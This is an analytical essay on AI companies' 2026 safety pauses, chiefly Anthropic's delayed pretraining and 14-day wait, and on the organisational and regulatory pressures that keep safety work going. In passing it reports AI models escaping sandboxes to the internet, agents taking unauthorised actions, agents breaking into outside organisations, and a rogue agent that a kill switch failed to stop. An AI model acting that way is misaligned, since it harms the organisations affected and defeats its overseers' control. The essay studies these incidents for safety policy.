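The delay that Dario Amodei announced on 30 November was different because no incident prompted it. Anthropic had planned to begin pretraining its next model in November but postponed this to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities from a very large amount of data. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, describes how the company is using the time. It has been moving staff to work on improving alignment and making its models' weights (the trained numbers) harder to steal. It is also checking whether new algorithms are safe, and whether models trained with them can still be monitored, before it uses them in training. Amodei says that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000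 security issues in its internal systems.

Amodei has promised a longer delay if safety and security work has not advanced far enough by January, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*. This condition is loose because it sets no level of security or alignment that Anthropic must reach, and Anthropic decides whether it has been met.

The model may also arrive less than six weeks late. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei acknowledged smaller-scale research continues and will make up part of the lost time. As a hypothetical example, if pretraining would have taken 20 weeks and six more weeks of experiments shortened it by 10 per cent, Anthropic would recover two of the six weeks.

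| What stopped | Stated trigger | Length | Condition or repairs | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models for customers | Hugging Face attack; signs that Astra might be Critical | Two weeks | Harden research systems, extend monitoring | Over by 18 August |
| OpenAI: largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same | At most 39 days | More evidence of working safeguards and aligned behaviour | Hold lifted on 28 August |
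| OpenAI: reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | A research model reached the internet | 11 days | Attack the research systems, repair the flaws | Resumed on 1 October |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Behaviour in internal tests | Open-ended | Meet the company's safety standards | Still held back on 18 November |
| Anthropic: some training and outside cyber evaluations | Unauthorised actions by agents during tests | Several weeks for training | Restrict internet traffic, block escapes automatically | Disclosed on 31 August |
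| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | No incident | At least six weeks | Satisfactory progress on safety and security | Decision due in January 2027 |

### What the 14-day wait delays

Along with the delay, Amodei announced the 14-day wait before a new frontier model helps build more capable successors. Work on safety and security is exempt. He calls the wait an experiment that Anthropic may lengthen, and compares it to the control rods that slow a nuclear reaction.

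The wait slows progress by less than 14 days, because Anthropic's researchers can go on using the previous model in the meantime. If the new model would make capabilities research *k* times as fast as the old one does, then

time lost = 14 × (1 − 1/*k*) days.

With a *k* of 1.5, each wait sets research back by 4.7 days, or 28 days over six generations. Olle Häggström calculated 84 days, on the generous assumption that no progress happens during a wait. With a *k* of 2, the total would be 42 days. The rule therefore delays research most when a new model is a large improvement on the last one, which is also when caution is most useful.

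The main benefit of waiting may be that staff get two weeks to examine a new model before it starts writing the code and running the experiments that shape its successor. A count of lost days leaves this out. If staff find a serious fault in that time, the discovery will be worth far more than the few days of delay. It is not known how often they will find one, since some faults could take months to show.

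### Whether rivals took advantage

Other developers also held back some models. ETV Bharat reported in September that Mark Zuckerberg had cited Meta's delay of its Muse model over safety and security concerns, while implying that the industry had no need to slow down. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and restricted access to it at first. It then released more Gemini 4 models, including Neon in mid-November.

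Google announced Argon on the tenth day of OpenAI's September pause and released Neon in the month when Anthropic had meant to start pretraining. A large model takes months to train and test, so Google must have made most of the relevant decisions before either rival announced anything, even though the timing could look like an attempt to profit from their caution. If Google did speed up in response, the effect would appear in 2027. Clearer evidence would be that Google had moved up an internal schedule soon after a rival's announcement, or had suddenly shifted computing power from safety tests to training.

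No developer is known to have ended a pause or relaxed a safeguard because its rivals had not slowed, even though OpenAI has said that its pause hurt its competitive position and that it decided to pause without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards. Anthropic announced its delay two weeks after Neon came out. These facts count against a simple ratchet, but they are not strong evidence, because five months is a short time and a company that did relax for this reason would probably not say so publicly.

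### Customers and investors

Customers seldom notice a pause in training when it happens. They keep using the current product and have a reason to leave only when the next model is late and a rival has something better, so any losses from Anthropic's delay would come well into 2027. Usage figures for a single day are especially poor evidence of those losses, because a launch, an outage or a news story can move them.

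OpenAI seems not to have been short of customers in September. Siddiqui reports that, within weeks of the summer pause, the company temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because use of Astra was straining its computing capacity. That demand mostly reflects the popularity of a new model, so it cannot show how much business OpenAI would have lost from the pause if it had launched nothing afterwards. A better measure would be how many business customers renewed their contracts, or moved spending to a competitor, in the months before and after each delay.

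Investors reacted faster. Anthropic had listed its shares on 19 November, and they rose 15.9 per cent to close at $106.45 on 30 November, the day of Amodei's announcement, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Investors did not punish the company for postponing its next product, though it might have expected that so soon after listing.

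The rise in Anthropic's share price does not show that investors were rewarding caution, though they could have reason to. In an example with invented numbers, a delay costs 1 per cent of the company's value and halves a 6 per cent chance of an accident that would destroy half of that value. The lower risk is worth 1.5 per cent, so the shares should rise by about half a per cent. The actual rise was far larger, so other news or the ordinary volatility of a new share probably explains most of it. Analysts normally separate such influences by comparing a share with its usual movements, but Anthropic's had been trading for less than two weeks.

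### Memory of incidents and the size of the lead

Most of the pauses began within weeks after an incident. This fits the simulation by Morrison and Wears, in which managers become more careful after a near miss but their care then fades. OpenAI's pauses ended quickly, but that is weak evidence of fading, because a pause for repairs should end when the repairs are finished. The controls that remained are better evidence, and they were stricter than before the attack. In mid-November, four months after it, OpenAI was still monitoring every internal deployment that used tools and training frontier models without live internet access.

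Memory had little time to fade, however. The escape in September renewed it, as did OpenAI's continuing review of its agents' past activity, which led the company to inform more than 100 organisations about incidents. An analyst would have to check the controls after a quiet year to see whether they last.

Anthropic's delay in November fits the pattern least well. After the summer pauses, the commentator known as Roon, widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, wrote that next time companies should act "proactively before there's any absurd loss of control events". *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei described the delay as proactive. However, Anthropic's agents had broken into three organisations earlier in the year, so the delay may still have been partly a response to those incidents.

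The race models also draw attention to how long each pause lasted compared with the lead a company stood to lose. Leads had lasted a median of about seven weeks. Every pause with a known length was shorter than that, and so is the minimum length of Anthropic's delay. OpenAI's hold on GPT-6.1 Astra has no end date, but the company was already developing that model's successor. The record of 2026 therefore shows that developers will accept delays when they can expect to stay competitive, but not that any of them would let a rival overtake it and stay ahead.

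Anthropic's delay comes closest to testing this, because six weeks would use up most of a typical lead. Amodei calls the time "very substantial" because leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". He puts their lead over the main Chinese developers at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases, and six weeks is about an eighth to a quarter of that. If Anthropic isn't satisfied in January and a competitor has just released a better model, its decision will be much more revealing than the original announcement.

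### Whether the delays were too small or self-serving

Häggström compares the AI race to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He took Amodei's first essay as a proposal to slow to 50, but revised the figure to 85 after reading about the 14-day wait. He thinks the driver should stop the car. The companies agree that they are not stopping. In The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*, Sam Altman says that by pacing "we do not mean 'stopping'", but he also says competitive pressure should never justify recklessness.

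METR's work at Anthropic supports the critics. After reviewing internal data and interviewing staff, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping. At that speed, progress that used to take 52 weeks takes 26. The full six-week delay raises that to 32, offsetting less than a quarter of the time Anthropic has gained.

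The reply is that Anthropic delayed to finish particular work before training a more dangerous model, and such a delay should last as long as the work requires. If the weights are much harder to steal in January than they were in November, six weeks may have been enough to secure them. This is a fair answer on security, because engineers can attack their own systems and see the result. It is less convincing on alignment, because nobody knows how long that work will take, and there is no agreed way to tell when it is done.

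Other critics distrust the companies' motives. Nolan points out that when the summer pauses became public, both companies were reportedly preparing to list their shares, and that they seemed to be competing to look more attuned to safety. Calls for stricter rules attract the same suspicion. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of "regulatory capture", in which a leading company shapes regulation to keep competitors out. The economist Alex Tabarrok answers that real capture is slow and happens mostly in private, whereas people are arguing about AI rules in public and are largely wary of the industry. His argument applies better to legislation than to the pauses, which the companies planned in private.

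A delay that also helps a company's reputation can still make an accident less likely. Motive matters more for predicting what the company will do next, since one that pauses for credit has little reason to pause when nobody is watching. The summer record slightly favours the companies on this point, because OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed their training pauses only after work had been stopped for some time, so they lost training time before they could get any credit. But both were under intense scrutiny after the July incidents and could expect questions about what they had done.

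Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the pauses were "a good first step" but that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing", not "just ad-hoc decisions to slow down". His criticism holds whatever the companies' motives were. Each company chose when to stop, what to exempt and when it had done enough, and usually told the public later. A developer could address much of this criticism without waiting for its rivals. At the start of a pause, it could publish which runs it had stopped and what result would let them restart, and give an outside evaluator enough access to confirm both.

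## Keeping up the pressure for safety inside a company

Most of the pauses of 2026 came soon after frightening incidents, but fear fades with time. Rasmussen warned that a safety campaign works only as long as people keep up the pressure. David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until he resigned in autumn 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, he argued in an essay for *The Atlantic* that OpenAI fixes problems only after they emerge.

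An example with invented numbers shows how standing rules can keep a company from drifting once concern about an incident fades. Suppose commercial pressure pushes the company towards the safety boundary with a constant strength of 3, and an incident creates concern with a strength of 8, which halves every six months. Concern alone outweighs the pressure for about eight and a half months. If standing rules add a constant 2, concern and rules together outweigh it for 18 months. If the rules add 3 or more, the company doesn't drift even after concern fades to nothing.

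### How NASA's reforms decayed

The night before the space shuttle *Challenger* took off in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol argued that cold weather could make the seals in its booster rockets fail. Managers overruled them, and seven astronauts died. According to Barkett and colleagues, schedule delays had reversed the burden of proof, so anyone urging caution had to show that a launch was unsafe.

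NASA did not fly another shuttle for 32 months. It created a headquarters safety office whose head reported to the agency's chief, and it moved control of the Shuttle programme from the Johnson Space Center in Houston to headquarters. The next 87 missions returned safely. In January 2003 insulating foam struck *Columbia*'s wing during launch, and on 1 February the shuttle broke up on re-entry, killing another seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that August that schedule pressure, a silent safety organisation and too little concern about unexpected behaviour had all returned.

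| Protection after *Challenger* | What became of it | When | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety office with authority across NASA | It never gained direct authority over safety staff elsewhere, who depended on the programmes they checked for money | From 1986 | Programmes kept control of budgets |
| Shuttle programme run from headquarters | NASA moved control back to Johnson | 1996 | Cost cutting and reorganisation |
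| Enough staff to check the work | The workforce fell from about 30,000 to 17,500, and a contractor took over most daily operations | 1993 to 2002 | Shrinking budgets and a belief that the Shuttle was a mature vehicle |
| Proof that each flight was safe | Managers came to treat foam strikes as a maintenance problem | Clear by October 2002 | Earlier strikes had done no serious harm |

Some of this was decay, but the safety office lacked independence from the start because the people it was meant to restrain still funded it. A reform with this flaw can look complete on an organisation chart.

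In October 2002, foam from the same part of the tank hit a booster on another shuttle. Managers let two more shuttles launch before the analysis of that strike was due, and the second was *Columbia*. They also had a February 2004 deadline for a major piece of the International Space Station, and distributed a screensaver that counted down to it. While *Columbia* was in orbit, engineers tried and failed three times to get pictures of the wing. Managers wanted proof of a problem before requesting the pictures, which the engineers needed to find out whether there was one.

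The 87 safe flights were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. If each flight had a 1 per cent chance of disaster, 87 in a row would still be safe about 42 per cent of the time. The Board also knew the outcome when it chose which decisions to examine. Hindsight affects its findings on budgets, staff numbers and lines of command less, because these were on record before the accident.

### Authority to stop a release

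A company can give someone outside the product chain the power to halt a release. Because a release then needs that person's agreement, the check works even when the chief executive is busy with other things. After *Columbia*, the accident investigation board recommended that NASA set up an independent technical authority, funded directly by headquarters and with no responsibility for schedule or cost. Barkett and colleagues want safety staff at AI developers to have a similar power, and say that managers under pressure to ship should not be able to override it.

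The main drawback is unnecessary delay. Suppose that 10 of every 200 releases are dangerous, and that a safety officer stops eight of those but also stops a tenth of the safe ones. She makes 27 stops, and 19 of them, or 70 per cent, are unnecessary. If each unnecessary stop delays a release by a week, the company loses 19 weeks to prevent eight dangerous releases. That may be well worth it, but her colleagues will mostly remember the unnecessary stops.

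The power therefore tends to fall out of use without anyone abolishing it. If she has stopped nothing for two years, product teams may have learned to prepare well, or she may have learned that a stop damages her career. A company can find out which by occasionally sending her a release plan with a serious flaw planted in it. Her authority to stop a system also depends on equipment that works, and drills test that too. One of the incidents Robinson cited involved an AI "kill switch" that failed to stop a rogue agent.

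### Shares of staff and computing power

If a company reserves a share of its resources for safety research, its safety researchers don't have to argue their case each time a product team wants the same computers. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how people could control AI much more capable than themselves. OpenAI promised this work 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then. An online guide by Inkeybit describes the promise as 20 per cent of OpenAI's total computing power, which would have been much larger. If the company's computing power later grew tenfold, 20 per cent of the original amount would be only 2 per cent of the new total.

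Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team about ten months after announcing it. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. *Fortune* reported, from unnamed sources, that it never received the promised amount and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests. These sources may have had grievances, but OpenAI never published figures showing that it had kept the promise.

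Scarcity alone cannot explain the failures at both NASA and OpenAI. NASA's Shuttle programme lost staff while its budget was shrinking, but OpenAI's computing power was growing fast. At both organisations, the people who controlled the resources also had a schedule to meet.

OpenAI increased its safety effort again in 2026. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that the company shifted between 5 and 10 per cent of its computing power towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. Monitoring takes extra computing power on top of this, and unlike a fixed grant, that amount grows with the amount of work monitored.

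Mathur reports that by the end of November Anthropic had transferred dozens of technical employees to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from the teams responsible for reinforcement learning, pretraining and running finished models. More than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders, were to follow. In a comment on StanislavKrym's (2026) post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, RogerDearnaley counts these transfers among several costly steps that went beyond the delay.

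Moving staff from capabilities to safety shifts the balance between the two more than hiring the same number of new safety staff. If a company has 1,000 people working on capabilities and 250 on safety, moving 150 of them changes the ratio of capabilities to safety staff from 4 to 1 to about 2 to 1. Hiring 150 new safety staff would change it to 2.5 to 1 and would not slow the capabilities work. But a manager can easily reverse a transfer, and the transferred staff may want to return to the work they were hired for.

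| Figure | Who reported it | What outsiders still need to know |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023: 20% of the computing power it had secured | OpenAI, as a promise | How much the team received |
| OpenAI, 2026: 5 to 10% of computing power moved to safety | Press reports; only OpenAI can measure it | The share before the move, what counts as safety, and how long it will last |
| OpenAI, 2026: about 20% extra for monitoring | OpenAI, as an estimate | How much of its work it monitors |
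| Anthropic, 2026: dozens of staff moved, over 100 to follow | Anthropic | The size of the teams they left, and how many stay |

A hundred people are roughly 2 per cent of Anthropic's employees, though probably a larger share of its researchers. They also moved while people were still afraid. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Google had disclosed break-ins by its own model as recently as September, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about them. The transfers show that Anthropic was willing to move scarce talent to safety during an alarming year. In his essay, Amodei calls the company's voluntary measures "first steps" that it hopes to formalise over time.

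When a promise to give safety research a fixed share of computing power fails, it is usually because the company relabels other work as safety research. A company that has promised 10 per cent can count work on making its chatbot follow instructions, which it would have done anyway. A better promise states an absolute amount as well as a share, keeps one definition of safety research, and lets the head of safety spend the allocation without asking a product manager. Keeping the promise slows the company's other research. If research speed is proportional to computing power, giving up 10 per cent lengthens a 30-week project to just over 33 weeks.

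### The burden of proof

If those who want to release a model must prove that it is safe, inattention delays the release, but if objectors must prove that it is dangerous, inattention lets the release go ahead. The difference matters most when the evidence is unclear. Suppose tests show that 60 per cent of proposed releases are safe and 5 per cent are dangerous, and leave the other 35 per cent in doubt. Requiring proof of safety holds back all the doubtful releases until somebody does more work, while requiring proof of danger lets them all through.

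Holding back a third of releases is expensive, so managers start to make exceptions or accept weaker proof. NASA kept its requirement to show that a flight was safe but stopped applying it to foam. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi sees a related weakness in the risk reports that Amodei wants the law to require, because a developer could write one that satisfied the rules without taking the exercise seriously.

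Barkett and colleagues suggest two habits that make empty proof harder to produce. The first is to treat earlier successful releases only as precedent, so that every more capable model needs its own evidence. The second is a pre-mortem, in which staff imagine before a release that it has gone badly wrong and write down the decisions that could have led to the failure. A pre-mortem takes perhaps a day and is most useful if someone checks the list again after the release. Otherwise, staff soon learn to list remote dangers that require no action.

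### Answers to dissent

In all three disasters that Barkett and colleagues studied, people raised concerns and managers overruled them, both through the proper procedures. A suggestion box or an open-door policy would therefore have changed little. Barkett and colleagues recommend that staff put safety objections on record, that managers reply in writing, and that the objections also go to someone outside the chain of command of the managers who want to ship. A written reply requires a named manager to give a reason that others can check later. For lesser problems, they point to American aviation's anonymous, no-blame reporting system.

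Answering objections takes time, and some will be trivial or repeat old ones. The more common failure is that replies become formulaic and people stop objecting or leave. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned in February 2026. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) quotes him as saying he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". Robinson said he should have stayed at OpenAI and fought for a fundamental change, but that the pace of work made this nearly impossible. In the week Robinson left, OpenAI also fired three safety researchers, according to thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*.

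None of this proves that either company punished dissent. Someone might resign even after getting a full and honest answer to their objection, and a company can have good grounds for dismissing a safety researcher. Outsiders should therefore ask for the written objections and the replies, since departures show only that some people were unhappy.

Outside evaluators can give employees another way to raise safety concerns. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study AI systems. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes Apollo's terms. Apollo's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but may not ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless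 OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal. An employee's warning could thus reach the public as a statement that OpenAI declined to confirm something. This is better than silence, but readers would have to guess what the warning was.

### Pay and promotion

Linking pay to safety gives people a reason to care about it on ordinary days, but it is hard to choose what to reward. Suppose a manager loses $5,000 of her bonus for each incident her team reports. If the team has eight near misses, and nobody would notice if five went unreported, she can keep $25,000 by hiding those five. The company would do better to reward teams for reporting and repairing weaknesses, and for finding faults that testers have planted.

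Employees' shares can outweigh a safety bonus. An employee who owns $2 million of stock gains $40,000 if a successful launch raises the price by 2 per cent, so a $10,000 safety bonus will not stop her hoping for a launch. Making employees hold their shares for years helps a little, because an accident would lower the price, but it gives them no extra reason to prevent an accident that would kill everyone.

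Promotion probably matters more than bonuses, and companies seldom write down how they decide it. Rasmussen observed that the criteria people actually use are often implicit in local practice and hard to state. A company may list safety in every job description and still promote whoever shipped the last model. If employees cannot name anyone who delayed a release and was later promoted, they will not believe the job descriptions.

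### Preset conditions for stopping and resuming

A company can decide before a launch which results would make it stop and what would allow it to restart, so that nobody has to win that argument during the launch. This makes the company less flexible, and a condition written in January may be badly chosen by June. But without set conditions, outsiders cannot tell what to expect. Constantin (2026) reported in mid-August, in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, that Anthropic saw no need to pause, but by the end of the month the company had disclosed a pause of its own.

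Until February 2026, Anthropic had a preset promise to pause. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* quotes Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, who had hoped such promises would lead to a treaty or legislation but said they had not. Karnofsky defended the change by comparing the company to a runner, who gets a better time by aiming for a personal record than for a world record. The comparison is a fair argument for more modest conditions but not for vague ones, because a runner trying to beat a personal record still has to know what it is.

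A promise to pause can also tempt a company to understate its models' abilities, as Anthropic's promise did. The temptation is easier to resist if the people who measure those abilities do not answer to the people whose work a pause would stop. A company could also let changes that tighten its pause rule take effect at once, but require 90 days' public notice for changes that weaken it, so that a team with a launch next month would gain nothing by rewriting the rule.

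### A checklist for outsiders

Thezvi objects that determined people can get round any rule, so there is no hope without a strong safety culture. He credits Anthropic with considerable effort to build one, but finds staff who assume they will muddle through because they run things better than their rivals. He is right that rules cannot replace conviction. But a company can lose that conviction when people leave, and outsiders can barely see it. Rules leave records that outsiders can use to tell lasting pressure for safety from a temporary campaign.

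| Sign of a lasting counter-gradient | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|
| The person who can stop a release is independent | Who sets that person's budget, pay and term of office; dates and results of stop drills |
| The company uses the power in quiet times | A stop that cost money and followed no publicised incident |
| Resources for safety last | Amounts and shares under one definition for at least four quarters, checked by an auditor |
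| Doubtful cases wait | The number of releases that went ahead by exception, with reasons |
| Dissent gets an answer | Counts of objections, time taken to reply, and decisions that changed; evaluators free to interview staff |
| Caution does not harm careers | Later promotions and departures of people who delayed a release or reported a problem |
| Conditions come before events | Dated rules for stopping and restarting, with notice before the company loosens them |
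| The arrangements outlive their champions | The same controls a year after the last major incident, and after the head of safety has left |

The last row is the hardest to fake and takes the longest to check. The latest publicly documented case of agents at OpenAI escaping to the internet was in September 2026, so nobody can apply the one-year test to the company before September 2027. Apollo's four months will end well before then.

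## Changing the terms of competition for every developer

A developer that keeps an expensive safeguard while its rivals drop theirs may fall behind at the frontier. If every developer has to keep the safeguard, they all still pay for it, but none falls behind as a result. Governments, insurers and industry bodies can therefore change the gradients in ways that a single company cannot. They can set a minimum standard for everyone, make unsafe operation more expensive, or make safety easier to see so that careful companies win more customers.

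### When a common rule removes the incentive to cut

Suppose companies A and B each decide whether to keep a safeguard. If both keep it, each earns 10. If only one cuts it, that company earns 13 and the other earns 4. If both cut it, neither gains an advantage and accidents become more likely, so each earns 7. A regulator then introduces a fine of 5 for any company it catches cutting the safeguard. The table shows what A earns from keeping or cutting it.

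| B's choice | No rule (A keeps, A cuts) | Regulator catches every breach (A keeps, A cuts) | Regulator catches 40% of breaches (A keeps, A cuts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| B keeps | 10, 13 | 10, 8 | 10, 11 |
| B cuts | 4, 7 | 4, 2 | 4, 5 |

Without a rule, company A earns 3 more by cutting the safeguard, whatever company B does. The same is true for B, so both cut it and each earns 7, instead of the 10 each would earn if both kept it. If every breach is fined, keeping the safeguard is more profitable. But if the regulator catches only 40 per cent of breaches, the expected fine falls to 2 and cutting is again more profitable. Each company then earns an average of 5, less than the 7 it would earn with no rule.

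A fine *F* removes the incentive when

*qF* > *g*,

where *q* is the chance of being caught and *g* is the gain from cutting. Here the regulator must catch more than 60 per cent of breaches, or raise the fine above 7.5 if it can catch only 40 per cent. The gain also changes with the competition. If a close rival appears and *g* rises to 6, a fine of 5 is too small even when the regulator catches everyone.

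A fine deters only companies that know they are cutting a safeguard. If a company's practice has drifted without it noticing, an inspector can help by pointing out the lapse, even without a penalty.

### Evaluators and audits

Embedded evaluators mainly raise the chance that somebody notices a breach. In his September essay, Amodei gave them the job of checking that a company keeps its safety commitments, reporting incidents, and examining both how it trains models and the finished products. If evaluators raised the detection rate in the example from 40 to 70 per cent, the fine of 5 would again deter breaches.

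Anthropic and OpenAI both promised this kind of access in September. By December, OpenAI had signed agreements with four organisations, and Amodei reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. The public still learns much less than the evaluators do. When METR reported on how quickly Anthropic was improving its models, Anthropic withheld much of the evidence for commercial reasons, according to Diario TI. Some secrecy is reasonable because rivals also read these reports, but a regulator could read the full version in confidence.

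Amodei cites bank supervision as a precedent, since regulators sometimes place supervisors alongside a bank's employees. Those supervisors work for an agency that can order the bank to change. An evaluator at an AI company can report a lapse, but the company risks only embarrassment unless a law attaches a penalty. A company's commitments also do nothing to restrain a rival that has made none.

Mandatory audits, as in Illinois's Senate Bill 315, extend outside checks to companies that would not volunteer for them. Their effect depends on the standard the auditor applies. If the auditor checks whether a company follows its own safety framework, a company that promises ten protections and maintains eight fails the audit, while one that promises only five and maintains them all passes it. Such an audit discourages companies from breaking their promises but also rewards them for promising less,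 so the law needs to set a minimum level of protection as well.

### Fines, liability and insurance

The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, require a developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict the model's availability on the European market or withdraw it. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

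A company with a turnover of €50 billion faces a maximum fine of €1.5 billion. If skipping a safeguard would earn it €200 million, the maximum fine deters it when the chance of being caught is above about 13 per cent. If the company expects a fine of only €300 million, that chance has to be above about 67 per cent. The Commission's record of using its powers will therefore affect the pressure on developers as much as the legal maximum does.

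The Act has less influence over work inside a company, such as the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, because it largely exempts research and testing done before a model reaches the market.

Liability raises the cost of an accident without requiring a regulator to decide in advance which safeguards are necessary. But a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion and lowers the chance of a $500 billion disaster by half a percentage point. It is worth $2.5 billion to society. If the company has only $100 billion to lose, the safeguard is worth just $0.5 billion to its owners, so they have no financial reason to buy it.

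Compulsory insurance could narrow this gap. If an insurer had to cover $300 billion of the damage, the safeguard would reduce the insurer's expected payout by $1.5 billion, so it could offer the company a discount larger than the safeguard's cost. This works only if insurers are willing to cover such a large loss and can tell which companies are careful. They can't tell from a system card alone, but embedded evaluators might help here too.

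Amodei wants to combine liability with regulation. In passages quoted by thezvi, he argues that companies should remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they comply with every AI law. That would give a company a reason to exceed the legal minimum when it knows about a danger the regulator missed.

### Agreements between rivals

Companies could try to avoid the outcome in the payoff table by agreeing to keep their safeguards. Competition law makes this difficult, because an agreement to release models later or improve them more slowly limits what customers can buy. Amodei acknowledges in his September essay that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would require government support.

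A good motive may not be a sufficient defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineering society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court held that the society could not justify the ban by claiming that competition itself was harmful.

Regulators and courts have good reasons to be suspicious of agreements between competitors. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to hold back pollution controls, and the case was settled. AI developers who can agree to slow their work on capabilities could also agree to slow their work on safeguards. Sharing test methods and incident reports is less risky, because it doesn't limit what any developer sells. The simplest way to arrange a delay is a law that sets the same wait for every developer, so that they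 don't need to agree on one themselves.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence lies between a private agreement and a law. President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, signed it on 29 September. The Associated Press described it as an accord to "self-police". It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but nobody can enforce it in court.

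Breaking a promise under the accord would bring bad publicity but no fine. If the publicity lowered the payoff for cutting the safeguard by 1 in the payoff table, a company whose rival kept the safeguard would still get 12 for cutting it, against 10 for keeping it. The accord could do more if it led customers, insurers or government buyers to reject companies that fail an audit. Amodei has welcomed the accord, but he argues that self-regulation cannot be enough because a single company that does not comply could endanger the public.

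### The proposals of 30 November 2026

On 30 November the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI published proposals within hours of each other. Amodei's essay offers "an early outline of possible frontier AI legislation" with five principles. The law would apply only to companies at the frontier.

| Principle | What a company would have to do | What would change for a company tempted to cut |
|---|---|---|
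| Risk assessment | Assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever it starts to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and report serious incidents | The common minimum covers private work as well as products |
| Testing and auditing | Submit to tests by government agencies or licensed outsiders, who look for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security | Regulators can block training, internal use or a release, so haste may cost the company its launch |
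| Embedded evaluators | Give outsiders employee-like access | Somebody is more likely to notice |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | Wait 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build its successor, except for safety work | Rivals must wait too |
| Pacing the frontier | Match any rise in capability above set thresholds with better safeguards | A company that finishes its safety work first can move first |

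The last principle would change the direction of competition most. If two companies are ready to train models above a threshold, and one needs six weeks to complete the required safeguards while the other needs ten, the first gains a month. Spending more on safety then becomes a way to get ahead, as long as companies cannot meet the requirement with work that looks good but protects nobody. Amodei prefers such thresholds to a limit on computing power. He leaves it to a qualified government agency to set them, so this part of the proposal depends on measurements that remain poor.

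As with Anthropic's much shorter 14-day wait, the waiting period would delay a company by less than its full length. The real delay would be 20 to 30 days if the new model made research one and a half times as fast. A company that waited alone would lose about half of a typical seven-week lead each time, but if its rivals waited as long, its lead would stay about the same. Amodei would let the agency extend the legal waiting period.

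If the law required a wait only for models stronger than everyone else's, the leader would have to wait while its rivals caught up. In the race models, a smaller lead gives companies more reason to cut safety, so they would be under more pressure to weaken any safeguard the law did not protect. The law would avoid this if it compared each developer's new model with that developer's previous one. A developer could also avoid the wait by splitting one large improvement into several that are each too small to meet the law's definition. To prevent that, the law could add up all improvement since the developer's last wait.

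OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman and Brockman argue that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if it were far more intelligent than its overseers. The limits could rise as safeguards improve and people become more capable. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each threshold.

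A limit of this kind would reduce the reward for finishing first. If no company is allowed to build a system far beyond human understanding, a company gains little by cutting safeguards to build one before its rivals do. But this only works if companies believe the limit will hold, because a company that expects a rival to ignore it has as much reason to hurry as before.

OpenAI says its September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and gives this as a reason for common standards. It decided to publish its perplexity scores over time to help create a common measure, although the scores are commercially sensitive.

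The two proposals differ most over who would enforce the rules. Amodei would give regulators the power to block a model. OpenAI would rely on standards that companies agree on, and Diario TI notes that OpenAI's post gives government no specific role. OpenAI's approach would therefore be quicker to start, but it would face the antitrust problem more directly and would have no obvious way to deal with a company that refused to join.

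### The employees' letter and Congress

AI company employees had already called for a slower pace in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. In thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the commentator Daniel Eth compares AI development to a car. A pause means stepping on the brakes, while pacing means keeping the brakes working and not attaching a rocket engine that nobody can turn off. He thinks most signatories still want better chatbots and medical advances.

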